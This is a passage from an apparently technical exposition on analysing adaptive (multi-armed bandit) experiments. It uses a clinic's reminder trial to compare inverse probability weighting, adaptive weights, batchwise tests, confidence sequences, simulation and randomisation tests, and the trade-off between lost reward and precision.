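Praharaj and Khamaru asked whether any rule could be stable and also have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt T$. Chen and Lu prove that none can. If a rule's worst-case regret $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, then $R_T S_T$ is at least of order $T^{3/2}$, where $S_T$ is the largest standard deviation that any arm's count can have. If $R_T$ is of order $\sqrt T$, then $S_T$ must be of order $T$, and this happens when two arms are equal. UCB\*, which achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate for two arms, must therefore be unstable.

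For example, suppose the clinic uses a rule that guarantees an expected loss of at most 50 attendances over 10,000 patients, whatever the gap. If the gap is 0.02, the worse reminder can get at most 2,500 patients on average. If the gap is zero and the rule treats the reminders alike, each gets 5,000 on average. But even with an equal split, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.01, so equally effective reminders often produce data that would be typical of a gap of 0.02. In those runs the rule has to favour one reminder heavily, and which one depends on luck.

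The conflict rules out only the best possible worst-case regret rate. UCB1 is stable and misses that rate by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. Chen and Lu also show that a larger bonus makes a UCB rule more stable but worsens its regret bound. Doubling UCB1's bonus would roughly halve the spread of the counts and double the worst-case regret bound.

In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for EXP3, which updates its assignment probabilities by exponential weighting. They add a penalty that keeps every probability away from zero. The modified rule is stable, and its regret is larger only by powers of $\ln T$. They also bound the error of the normal approximation at any sample size.

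Powers of a logarithm can be large at practical sample sizes. One setting the paper proposes gives every arm a probability of at least $(\ln T)^2/\sqrt T$. For 10,000 patients this minimum is 0.85, which is impossible with two reminders because their probabilities must sum to 1. It doesn't fall to 0.05 until there are about 37 million patients. The paper reports good coverage in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 rounds, but the formula printed for those runs gives a minimum probability of 4.8. Since no probability can exceed 1, the actual settings must have been different.

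### Simulating the planned rule with equal arms

These theorems describe very long runs of idealised rules. The clinic can check its own design before sending any reminders:

1. Set every arm to the same plausible attendance rate.
2. Run the whole design at least 10,000 times, including its priors, batches, delays and any rule for stopping early.
3. Plot each arm's share of the patients across the runs.
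4. Record how often the true rate lies above the ordinary interval and how often it lies below, and count the false positives when comparing the arms.
5. Repeat with other base rates, with a gap of about $1/\sqrt T$, and with the gap the clinic expects.

The first case to simulate is equal arms, because ordinary confidence intervals fail there under Thompson sampling and MOSS. Chen and Lu prove that the intervals fail just as badly at gaps of order $1/\sqrt T$ for rules with the best worst-case regret rate. With 10,000 patients, such a gap is about 0.01, so a simulation with a gap of 0.1 could miss the problem. The expected gap also needs its own check, because ordinary Thompson sampling may give A to fewer than 200 patients, and a theorem about long runs is little reassurance about an average over so few.

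The table gives approximate values for 10,000 patients and two reminders, each with an attendance rate of 0.5. The values come from the calculations and limits above, with normal draws for Thompson sampling.

| Rule | Standard deviation of A's count | True rate above the 95% interval | True rate below the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for every patient | 50 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| UCB1 | 820 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
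| Thompson sampling | 2,900 | 7% | 2% |
| Explore with 100 patients, then send the leader to 90% | 4,000 | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last rule has the widest spread but almost correct coverage, so the clinic should not reject a design for its spread alone. When the spread is wide, the clinic should look closely at the coverage. If the coverage is poor, the clinic can explore more, take the interval's endpoints from the simulated distribution of $Z$, or plan to use weighted estimators or confidence sequences.

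The number of runs limits what the check can detect. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated coverage of 95% is about 0.2 percentage points, so a fall to 94% would be obvious.

Simulation is harder after the experiment, when the analyst has to fit the simulator to data that the rule collected. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses a simulator fitted to collected data to build confidence intervals for a rule's expected average reward. Its main theorem assumes that a fixed assignment rule collected the original data. The argument can extend to adaptive rules that converge uniformly to a fixed one, but Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy generally don't converge this way.

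## Correcting estimates for adaptive assignment

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) can remove the bias of the arm averages if the clinic recorded each patient's assignment probabilities. It gives every patient a score for each reminder $w$,

$$\hat\Gamma_t(w) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t = w\}\,Y_t}{e_t(w)},$$

and estimates the reminder's attendance rate by averaging its scores over all $T$ patients. If a patient had a 0.1 chance of getting A, got it and attended, the patient's score for A is 10. Patients who missed the appointment or got B have a score of 0 for A.

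### Why the weighted estimate is unbiased

Given the history, $e_t(w)$ is a known number, and the reminder is independent of the patient's potential outcomes. Therefore

$$E[\hat\Gamma_t(w) \mid H_t] = \frac{P(W_t = w \mid H_t)\,E[Y_t(w)]}{e_t(w)} = \mu_w.$$

Each score has the right expected value whatever happened earlier, so the average of the scores does too. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that this works because we divide by $T$, which is fixed, rather than by the number of times the arm was used, which is random.

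We can check this with a randomised version of the earlier two-patient experiment. Patient 1 gets A, which has a true rate of 0.5. Patient 2 gets A with probability 0.9 if patient 1 attended and 0.1 otherwise. The expected arm average for A is only 0.40. The expected IPW estimate is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 if patient 1 attends and (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 if not, which gives 0.5 overall.

IPW also corrects the comparison of reminders D and E, which were equally good but used in different proportions in a snowy week and a mild one. Dividing each week's attendances by the probability of assignment gives 20/0.5 + 54/0.9 = 100 for D and 20/0.5 + 6/0.1 = 100 for E. With 200 patients, the estimated attendance rate is 0.5 for both. Li and Zhao's guarantees for IPW rely only on the assignment probabilities. Like Ham and colleagues, they target the average over the patients in the experiment, so the guarantees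 hold even if attendance rates change over time.

### Reducing the variance with an outcome model

For outcomes of 0 and 1, the variance of one score is

$$\frac{\mu_w}{e_t(w)} - \mu_w^2.$$

If the true rate is 0.5, the variance of a single inverse-probability-weighted outcome is 4.75 when the probability of assigning the reminder is 0.1 and about 0.31 when it is 0.9. If the patient is certain to get the reminder, the variance is 0.25.

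Some of the increase is unavoidable because few patients provide an outcome for A. If the clinic sends A with probability 0.1 to each of 1,000 patients, only about one in ten gets it, and A's arm average has a variance of about 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The IPW estimate has a variance of 0.00475, nearly twice as much, because it also varies with the number of patients who happen to get A.

An outcome model removes this extra variance. Let $\hat m_t(w)$ be a prediction of the outcome that uses only earlier patients, such as the arm average so far. The doubly robust score starts from the prediction and weights only the prediction's error:

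$$\hat\Gamma_t(w) = \hat m_t(w) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\,\big(Y_t - \hat m_t(w)\big).$$

The prediction cancels in expectation, so the score is unbiased even if the model is poor. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcomes, the score's variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{e_t(w)} + \frac{1 - e_t(w)}{e_t(w)}\,\big(\mu_w - \hat m_t(w)\big)^2.$$

At an assignment probability of 0.1, a correct prediction of 0.5 reduces the variance from 4.75 to 2.5. A prediction of 0.4 gives 2.59, so a moderate error does little harm. The name "doubly robust" comes from observational studies, where such an estimate is accurate in large samples if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome model is right. A clinic that runs its own algorithm knows the probabilities, so a poor model only reduces precision.

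If the rule uses context, the probability and the prediction should both depend on that context. In the example where A works better for patients under 40, the scores can recover the overall rates of 0.5 and 0.6 if the rule assigns each reminder to some patients in each age group.

### Unbiased but not normal

Suppose the two equal arms from the earlier example have rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. After a short exploration phase of fixed length, the leader gets probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and the other arm gets $\varepsilon$.

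In a later round, the IPW score of an arm with assignment probability $e$ has mean 0 and variance $E[Y^2]/e = 1/e$. Once the leader is known, these scores are independent, and the few exploration rounds become negligible as the run grows. Each arm leads in half of all runs, so $\sqrt T$ times the estimate approaches a mixture of two normal distributions:

$$\tfrac12\,N\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right) + \tfrac12\,N\!\left(0, \tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

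(Bibaut and Kallus give the same variances in their text, but their displayed formula has different ones.)

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two variances are 1.1 and 10. A 95% interval that assumes a normal distribution with the overall variance of 5.6 almost never misses the true value when the arm leads, but misses it in about 14% of the runs in which the arm trails.

In this example, the analyst can fix the problem by estimating the standard error from the run itself, which shows which of the two variances applies. This is not enough if exploration lasts for half the run, because an arm's early luck then contributes to the estimate and determines its standard error, which is small after a lucky start and large after an unlucky one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true mean lies below the 95% interval in about 3.0% of runs and above it in 2.0%. With the ordinary interval around the arm average,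 the true mean lies above the interval more often than below it.

### Adaptive weights

Hadad and colleagues restore normality by giving the doubly robust scores unequal weights $h_t(w)$, which may depend on the history:

$$\hat\mu_w = \frac{\sum_t h_t(w)\,\hat\Gamma_t(w)}{\sum_t h_t(w)}.$$

The variance of the weighted sum is roughly proportional to $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$, so the weights should make this sum predictable. The simplest choice is $h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T}$, which makes every term equal to $1/T$. An attendance recorded at a probability of 0.1 then counts three times as much as one recorded at 0.9, instead of nine times. If exploration lasts half the run, each half contributes half of the variance whichever arm leads, and the limiting distribution is normal. The estimate is slightly biased in finite samples because the total of the weights is random, but in this example the bias is a little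 over half that of the arm average.

Other weights can be more precise. We can think of the sum $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$ as a budget of 1. Before each patient, the analyst's formula spends a fraction $\lambda_t$ of what remains, and the last patient gets the rest. The simple weights spend the budget evenly. The "two-point" weights of Hadad and colleagues spend it sooner on an arm that appears to be losing, because later outcomes with that arm will have very small probabilities:

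$$\lambda_t = \frac{e_t}{T-t+1} + (1-e_t)\,\frac{t^{-\alpha}}{t^{-\alpha} + \frac{T^{1-\alpha} - t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $t^{-\alpha}$ describes how fast the lowest permitted assignment probability falls. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and patient 1,000 of 10,000 has a 0.05 chance of getting A, the formula allocates 0.029% of the remaining budget to that patient, compared with 0.011% under an even split.

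The method requires the following:

- The experimenter knows the assignment probabilities and keeps them above a multiple of $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Thompson sampling therefore needs an explicit minimum.
- Each arm's outcomes have the same distribution throughout.
- Either the outcome model converges to the arm's true mean or the assignment probabilities converge.
- The experimenter fixes the length of the run in advance.

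Hadad and colleagues tested the weights on three arms under Thompson sampling, which assigned each arm with probability at least $t^{-0.7}/3$ in round $t$. The true means were equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart, and the longest runs had 100,000 rounds. The unweighted doubly robust estimate was unbiased but had large errors, and its standardised distribution was far from normal when the arms were equal. Ordinary intervals around arm averages covered the true mean much too rarely when the gaps were small or zero. Both kinds of adaptive weights gave roughly correct coverage, and the two-point weights gave narrower intervals. The weighted estimates were close to normal even for the worst arm in the longest runs with large gaps, which had only about 50 observations. But the arm average often had a smaller mean squared error, so an analyst may reasonably prefer it as a point estimate.

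The theorem for the difference between two arms' weighted estimates also assumes that the ratio of their estimated variances converges, which can fail when the arms are equally good. Weighting the differences $\hat\Gamma_t(B) - \hat\Gamma_t(A)$ directly avoids this assumption. Hadad and colleagues found that estimating the arms separately had more power in their experiments, but they note that weighting the differences may work better under drift.

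For contextual bandits, Bibaut and Kallus describe a version that divides each score by its estimated standard deviation given the history. Its guarantee requires that assignment probabilities fall no faster than $t^{-1/2}$.

### Analysing each batch separately

If the clinic updates its probabilities once a week, each week is a conventional randomised experiment. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, use this to construct a simple test. For each of $J$ batches of $n$ patients, let $\hat\Delta_j$ be B's attendance rate minus A's, and let $n_{jA}$ and $n_{jB}$ be the numbers of patients on each reminder. (The paper's printed estimator has the opposite sign from its definition of the effect.) To test whether the true effect is $\Delta$, we calculate

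$$\frac{1}{\sqrt J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sqrt{\frac{n_{jA}\,n_{jB}}{n}}\;\frac{\hat\Delta_j - \Delta}{\sigma}.$$

Each term is approximately standard normal given the earlier batches, regardless of the split they led to. The terms are therefore approximately independent, so the whole statistic is approximately standard normal, even when the arms are tied.

Suppose 250 patients a week get the reminders, split 125 to 125 in the first week and 25 to 225 in the second. B is ahead by 0.12 in the first week and by 0.04 in the second. The square roots in the formula are 7.9 and 4.7, so the combined estimate is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.056 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Weighting the weeks by their precision would reduce the standard error to 0.054. The batchwise method avoids precision weights, despite this small gain, because chance results in the first week would then affect how much each week counts.

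The theorem applies as the batches grow in size while their number stays fixed. It requires every assignment probability to stay above $n^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, and the outcome variance to be the same in both arms. Attendance rates may change from week to week as long as the effect stays the same. If the effect also changes, the analyst can report simultaneous intervals for the weekly effects.

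In simulations with batches of 25 and assignment probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the batchwise test controlled false positives better than adaptive weights with fewer than about 300 observations. From about 500 observations, adaptive weights also had the right false positive rate, and slightly more power. When the baseline drifted, the batchwise test still controlled false positives and sometimes had much more power than the alternatives, whose guarantees don't cover drift. A clinic with weekly batches and seasonal attendance therefore has good reason to choose the batchwise test.

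### Confidence sequences

The methods so far assume that the clinic decides in advance when to stop. If it instead checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval at 40 equally spaced times and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good reminders about 30% of the time, even with equal randomisation.

A confidence sequence, defined by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all cover the truth together with a stated probability:

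$$P(\mu \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

For ordinary intervals, the probability is $1-\alpha$ separately for each $n$. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the key difference as placing "for all $n$" inside the probability statement. When all the intervals hold, so does the one at the moment of stopping, whatever the reason for stopping.

This protects against adaptive assignment too. As in the proof for UCB1, we can imagine a list of outcomes for reminder A, drawn up before the first patient arrives. The assignment rule and the decision to stop only determine how far down the list the clinic gets, so a sequence that is valid at every point on the list is valid at the point the clinic reaches. The sequence doesn't require assignment probabilities, so it also works for UCB1 and the greedy rule.

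The argument behind LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid provides a simple example. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the arm average is within

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}\sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\ln\frac{n+\rho}{\rho\,\alpha^2}}$$

of the true rate for every $n$. For outcomes between 0 and 1 we can set $\sigma = 1/2$, and the analyst chooses the positive number $\rho$ in advance to make the intervals narrowest at the sample sizes that matter most. With $\rho = 100$ and 95% confidence, the intervals extend this far either side of the average:

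| Patients on the reminder | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.183 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

These intervals are 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as ordinary ones. The ratio is larger for a treatment effect if we combine two confidence sequences, each with 97.5% confidence. With 5,000 patients on each reminder, the interval for the effect extends 0.048 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary interval. With an equal split and an observed effect of 0.1, the combined interval excludes zero after about 2,150 patients in total. An ordinary interval with a sample size fixed in advance would need only about 380.

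Howard and colleagues derive a more refined confidence sequence that adapts to the observed variance, which can make it narrower when attendance rates are near 0 or 1. Exact sequences still need some prior knowledge, such as the range of the outcomes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) relaxes this requirement by constructing sequences that are approximately valid in large samples. Their width depends on the data's variance, and they can be used with IPW and doubly robust estimates. Because they need large samples, they are not a reliable basis for the clinic to stop after a handful of patients.

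Bibaut and Kallus explain when this protection is worthwhile. A sequence protects against the worst possible stopping rule, so it is more cautious than necessary if the actual rule is milder. But if the clinic stops as soon as the sequence excludes zero, it is using the rule that makes a false positive most likely. A well-calibrated sequence is then no more cautious than necessary, and the analyst can report its result without a second analysis.

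### Simulating the experiment

The analyst can simulate an estimate's actual distribution instead of forcing it to be normal. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Bibaut and Kallus describe a method from 1990 that simulates the experiment for every combination of attendance rates on a grid and rejects the combinations that rarely produce data like those observed. The method works for any assignment rule, but with five arms and 100 candidate rates for each, testing a single rate for one arm means simulating 100 million combinations of rates for the other four.

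*Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that simulating an experiment with the other arms set to their observed averages fails even in very long runs. It considers a rule that explores two equal arms, A and B, for half the run and then commits to the leader. The error in B's average is about as large as the lead that decides which arm is chosen, so the simulation gets A's chance of being chosen wrong. In the paper's simulations, the false positive rate was up to 12 percentage points too high.

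Their remedy is "simulation with optimism". To test whether A's true rate could be 0.5, the analyst does the following:

1. Take the observed average of every other arm and add a small amount, such as $\ln \ln n/\sqrt n$ for an arm with $n$ uses.
2. Simulate the whole experiment many times with these rates, a rate of 0.5 for A and the original assignment rule.
3. Reject 0.5 if A's observed average is among the lowest or highest 2.5% of its simulated averages.
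4. Repeat this for other candidate rates. The confidence interval contains the rates that the test does not reject.

Raising the other arms' rates makes the simulated rule use A less, so A's simulated averages vary more and the test becomes more cautious. Cho and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is correct in long runs for the explore-then-commit rule above, for a version of UCB1, and for rules that keep exploring at a fixed rate when there is a single best arm. The proof doesn't cover ordinary Thompson sampling with tied arms.

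In tests with three arms and 200 to 1,600 rounds, the intervals had similar coverage to those from adaptive weights and were up to 50% narrower for the worst arm. Each setting had only 200 runs, so an estimated coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The researchers also reanalysed a survey experiment that used batched Thompson sampling to compare wordings of ballot measures. The intervals were up to 0.1 narrower for the least popular wordings but up to 0.059 wider for some popular ones.

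In *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments*, Niu and Ren (2026) prove that weighted IPW estimates from two-stage experiments approach a weighted sum of normal variables, where the first stage's result influences the second stage's weights. An analyst can simulate this limit directly instead of rerunning the experiment, and the computing time doesn't depend on the number of patients. The limit is normal when the gap is large and can be skewed when the gap is close to zero.

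Whether simulation gives more power than a normal test depends on the data. Bibaut and Kallus report that, for two batches of Thompson sampling, the plain difference in means with simulated cut-offs had more power than the batchwise test at every effect size compared. Niu and Ren compared nine tests and found that none was best overall. The batchwise test could be more powerful for discrete outcomes, while adaptively weighted tests with simulated cut-offs did better for continuous ones. These results give the clinic, whose outcome is yes-or-no, no strong reason to abandon the simpler batchwise test.

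### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test needs no model of the outcomes. It starts from the hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference to anyone, so every outcome would have been the same under any assignment. The analyst keeps the outcomes fixed, redraws the assignments with the original rule, and checks how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

The ECMO trial is small enough to calculate this by hand. The investigators drew each treatment from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for the standard treatment. A survival added a ball for the treatment used, and a death added one for the other treatment. The one infant who received the standard treatment and died was the second of the twelve. If the treatments were equivalent, that infant would have died in any case. All eleven survivors could then have been on ECMO in two ways:

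- The urn produces the actual assignments, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/13 = 1/26.
- The urn assigns all twelve infants to ECMO, with probability 1/78.

The sum is 0.051, the p-value given earlier for an analysis that takes account of the design.

*Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) extends such tests to trials where early results also decide whom to recruit or which hypothesis to test. In its example, a trial first recruits patients with low and high genetic risk, then continues with only the high-risk group if that group's results look promising. Because the trial analyzes this group only after a good start, the test keeps only the redrawn assignments that would have led to the same selection. It controls false positives for the selected group and is likely to be more powerful than a test that discards the first-stage data. The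 experimenters must record exactly what information they used to make the selection.

These tests remain valid when attendance changes over time or patients' outcomes are related. However, rejecting the hypothesis only shows that the reminder affected at least one patient. Freidling and colleagues also construct confidence intervals, but these assume continuous outcomes and the same effect for everyone, so they aren't suitable for attendance data.

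### Choosing a method

Analysts can't use IPW with deterministic rules such as UCB1, and a randomisation test doesn't help because redrawing the assignments would reproduce the original ones. Dimakopoulou and colleagues suggested replacing the missing probabilities with estimates based on how often the rule had used each arm, but Hadad and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a normal distribution. The analyst can still use an ordinary interval if the rule is stable, simulate the experiment, or use a confidence sequence.

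The table assumes that the experimenter recorded the assignment probabilities wherever the rule was randomised.

| Assignment rule | Question | Stopping plan | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with a minimum probability | One arm's true mean | Fixed length | Doubly robust scores with adaptive weights |
| Randomised, updated in large batches | Treatment effect, with a baseline that may drift | Fixed number of batches | Batchwise estimator |
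| Randomised, in two stages | Whether two arms' means differ | Fixed length | Batchwise test, or weighted IPW with simulated cut-offs |
| Any randomised rule | Whether the treatment affected anybody | Fixed length | Randomisation test, conditional on any selection |
| UCB1 | Arm means or their difference | Fixed length | Ordinary interval checked by simulation, or simulation with optimism |
| Explore-then-commit | Arm means or their difference | Fixed length | Exploration data alone, or simulation with optimism |
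| Any rule, including deterministic ones | Arm means or their difference, with bounded outcomes and constant means | Any time | Confidence sequences for the arm averages |
| Randomised, with contexts | Treatment effect in the whole population | Any time after a large initial sample | Asymptotic confidence sequence with doubly robust scores |

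## Deciding how much reward to give up for precision

If the clinic sends reminder A to only a few patients, it will collect too few outcomes to estimate the effect precisely, whichever estimator the analyst uses. The designer therefore has to decide how many attendances to give up for a more precise estimate.

### The price of precision

Suppose the clinic fixes the split of its 10,000 patients in advance:

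| Patients on A | Attendances lost | Standard error of the effect | Standard error × √loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.166 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.071 | 0.158 |

When A is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from A's average. The standard error is then about $0.5/\sqrt{n_A}$ and the loss is $0.1\,n_A$, so the last column approaches $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.1} = 0.158$. Halving the standard error means losing four times as many attendances. Near an equal split, the same improvement requires an even larger increase in the loss, because B's average is then uncertain too. Going from 1,000 patients on A to 5,000 multiplies the loss by five but reduces the standard error by only 40%.

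The reward given up also depends on the gap. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, getting a standard error of 0.036 would mean giving up 2 attendances instead of 20.

### The Pareto condition

Simchi-Levi and Wang, in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that adaptive rules can't escape this exchange. They consider designs that combine an assignment rule with an estimator. A design is Pareto optimal if no other design can improve its regret or its estimation error without making the other worse. They judge both by the worst case over all problems and ignore constants and logarithms. By this standard, a design for two arms is Pareto optimal if and only if

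$$\max_{\text{problems}}\ (\text{expected error of the estimated effect}) \times \sqrt{\text{cumulative regret}}$$

stays bounded as the run grows.

The proof that no design can do better compares two worlds, as the Lai-Robbins argument does, but here the same arm is best in both. B's attendance rate is 0.6 in each world, while A's is 0.5 in one and $0.5 - d$ in the other. Only outcomes with A are distributed differently in the two worlds, and the regret determines how many of them the clinic observes. If it loses 20 attendances on average in the first world, it has sent A to an average of 200 patients. With $d = 0.035$, about one standard error of A's average, the two worlds often produce similar data, so any estimator will often be wrong by at least $d/2$ in one of them. In general, the worlds are hard to distinguish while $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\text{gap}/\text{regret}}$, so the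 error can't shrink faster than that.

Simchi-Levi and Wang's algorithm achieves this limit by continuing to test arms it has already ruled out:

1. Keep a running total of each arm's inverse-probability-weighted rewards.
2. Assign arms at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with these totals.
3. Rule out an arm once its total is behind the leader's by more than a threshold proportional to $\sqrt t$.
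4. Go on assigning each ruled-out arm with probability $1/(Kt^\alpha)$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
5. Estimate the effect as the difference between the two totals, divided by the number of rounds $n$.

Up to logarithms, the regret is of order $n^{1-\alpha}$ and the error is of order $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$, so the error times the square root of the regret stays constant. The clinic would keep splitting its patients equally with $\alpha = 0$, but with $\alpha = 1/2$ it would give A to about 100 of the 10,000 patients if it ruled A out early. *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* also gives a version for trials with $M$ batches, where the regret is of order $n^{1/M}$ or $n^{1-\alpha}$, whichever is larger. So with two batches, raising $\alpha$ above 1/2 doesn't improve the regret guarantee.

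These rates are of little use for predicting what happens with 10,000 patients. With the constants from the proof, the threshold at the end of the run is about 74,000, but neither reminder's lead can exceed 20,000. So the clinic would never rule out A and would split its patients almost equally, whatever $\alpha$ it chose.

The published simulations must have used a lower threshold, because $\alpha$ did make a difference over 1,000 rounds. As $\alpha$ rose, regret fell and the final estimates became more variable. Equal randomisation gave the most precise estimates, and ordinary UCB had the lowest regret. The test was easy, though, because a single outcome from each arm showed which was better. One arm's rewards always lay between 0.6 and 1, and the other's between −1 and −0.6.

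A designer can't use the worst-case criterion to choose $\alpha$, because even an equal split satisfies it. The criterion doesn't distinguish between 0.221 and 0.158 in the first table. The main results also assume that the gap stays large as the run gets longer, so they don't cover problems where the arms are nearly equal and precision requires giving up little reward.

### Neyman allocation

Precision alone can be a reason to adapt. The split in proportion to standard deviations that Robbins recommended is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. With $N$ patients and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$, it gives arm $i$

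$$n_i = N\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

With two arms, this reduces the variance of the estimated effect by $(\sigma_A - \sigma_B)^2/N$ compared with an equal split. The reminders' standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.49, so the variance falls by only about 0.01%.

If the attendance rates were 0.5 for A and 0.95 for B, the standard deviations would be 0.50 and 0.22. Neyman allocation would send A to 70% of patients and reduce the variance by 13%, but fewer patients would attend than with an equal split because A is the worse reminder. If the rates were 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, it would send B to 70% of patients, which would improve both precision and attendance.

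The experimenter rarely knows the standard deviations beforehand and has to learn them during the experiment. *Confidence Horizons* notes that adaptive versions can match the variance of true Neyman allocation in very long runs. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, ask when adapting already pays in shorter ones. Their design first gives every arm the same number of pilot patients. It then assigns the remaining patients with probabilities $p_i$ proportional to the estimated standard deviations, and estimates the means by inverse probability weighting centred on the pilot averages $\hat\mu_i$. The total squared error is no greater than with an equal split if and only if

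$$E\left[\sum_i \frac{(\sigma_i - p_i \sum_j \sigma_j)^2}{p_i} + \sum_i (\mu_i - \hat\mu_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right)\right] \le K\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2.$$

The right side is the most the experimenter could gain from Neyman allocation. On the left, the first sum is the loss from using imperfect probabilities and the second is the loss from errors in the pilot averages, and small probabilities make both larger.

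For normally distributed rewards, Lin and colleagues calculate the smallest pilot that makes adapting worthwhile. The last row of the table shows the result of the same formula for the reminders.

| Standard deviations of the arms | Largest possible reduction in squared error | Total pilot size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 43% | 12 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 18% | 80 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1.7% | 260 |
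| 0.50, 0.49 | 0.01% | about 14,400 |

In simulations of the first case with 500 observations, a pilot of 8 more than doubled the squared error compared with an equal split. A pilot of 12 reduced it by 12%, and a pilot of 28 by 32%. The clinic would need a pilot larger than its whole experiment, so if it cares only about precision, it should split its patients equally.

### Scoring precision and reward together

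Lin and colleagues also combine the two goals in a single score, which the designer tries to minimise:

$$\lambda \sum_i (\text{root mean squared error of arm } i) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{average regret per patient}).$$

The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. If the gap $\Delta_i$ and standard deviation were known, the best share of patients for a worse arm in a long run would be about

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i}{2\Delta_i\sqrt{N}}\right)^{2/3}.$$

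With $\lambda = 1/2$, the clinic would send A to roughly 850 patients and lose 85 attendances, giving a standard error of 0.018. The best possible score shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. With eight times as many patients, the clinic would send A to four times as many, which would halve A's standard error. A's share of patients would also halve, and so would the average regret. This growth rate corresponds to $\alpha = 1/3$ in Simchi-Levi and Wang's algorithm.

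Lin and colleagues propose three rules that achieve the same rate without knowing the gaps or standard deviations:

- The plug-in rule (PORP) repeatedly estimates the best shares and assigns arms accordingly, with a minimum number of uses for each arm.
- The static mixing rule (SARP) explores with probability $c\,t^{-1/3}$, for example by choosing an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise it follows an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Thompson sampling.
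- The Neyman-adaptive mixing rule (NARP) estimates how often to explore, and explores arms in proportion to $\sigma_i^{2/3}$. It also sets a minimum number of uses.

With $c = 1$, static mixing would send A to about 350 of the clinic's patients through exploration, at a cost of 35 attendances.

The rules performed differently in a simulation with eight arms, 1,000 rounds and $\lambda = 1/2$. ForcingBalance, a 2017 algorithm, tracks an estimated best allocation.

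| Rule | Sum of root mean squared errors | Average regret | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed shares, with everything known | 1.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| ForcingBalance | 2.06 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| Plug-in | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| Neyman-adaptive mixing | 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Equal split | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Static mixing | 3.10 | 0.45 | 1.78 |

Static mixing did no better than an equal split here because it estimated the worse arms so poorly. It beat Neyman-adaptive mixing in another simulation, where one arm was clearly the best.

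Lin and colleagues then used data from a field experiment with 1,330 remote interns, which compared five formats for online contact with colleagues. They simulated performance ratings for up to 5,000 interns by drawing from the recorded ratings. The plug-in rule had the best score of the rules that could be used in practice, and the adaptive rules' advantage over an equal split grew with the number of interns. However, the equal split gave the most precise estimates because the five formats had similar variances. The adaptive rules scored better only because they reduced regret, which the researchers had given 90% of the weight in the score.

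### Contexts, combinations and networks

Using contexts can reduce the reward given up for precision. In *Beyond ATE*, Li and colleagues derive the trade-off for each problem instead of the worst case, and find that a design can usually beat the worst-case designs on both regret and error. Their algorithm divides people into segments and rules out arms separately in each. Both equal randomisation and pure regret minimisation are suboptimal for the combined goals. Li and colleagues also prove that every setting of the privacy-preserving version leads to a treatment policy with the best achievable rate of simple regret. A designer who only wants a good policy for later use therefore needn't give up reward for extra precision.

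Variation between people can also provide exploration without any loss of reward. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 showing that sufficiently diverse contexts can improve on the usual trade-off. But if the clinic sends each age group only the reminder that works better for that group, the analyst again has to rely on a model to extrapolate between the groups.

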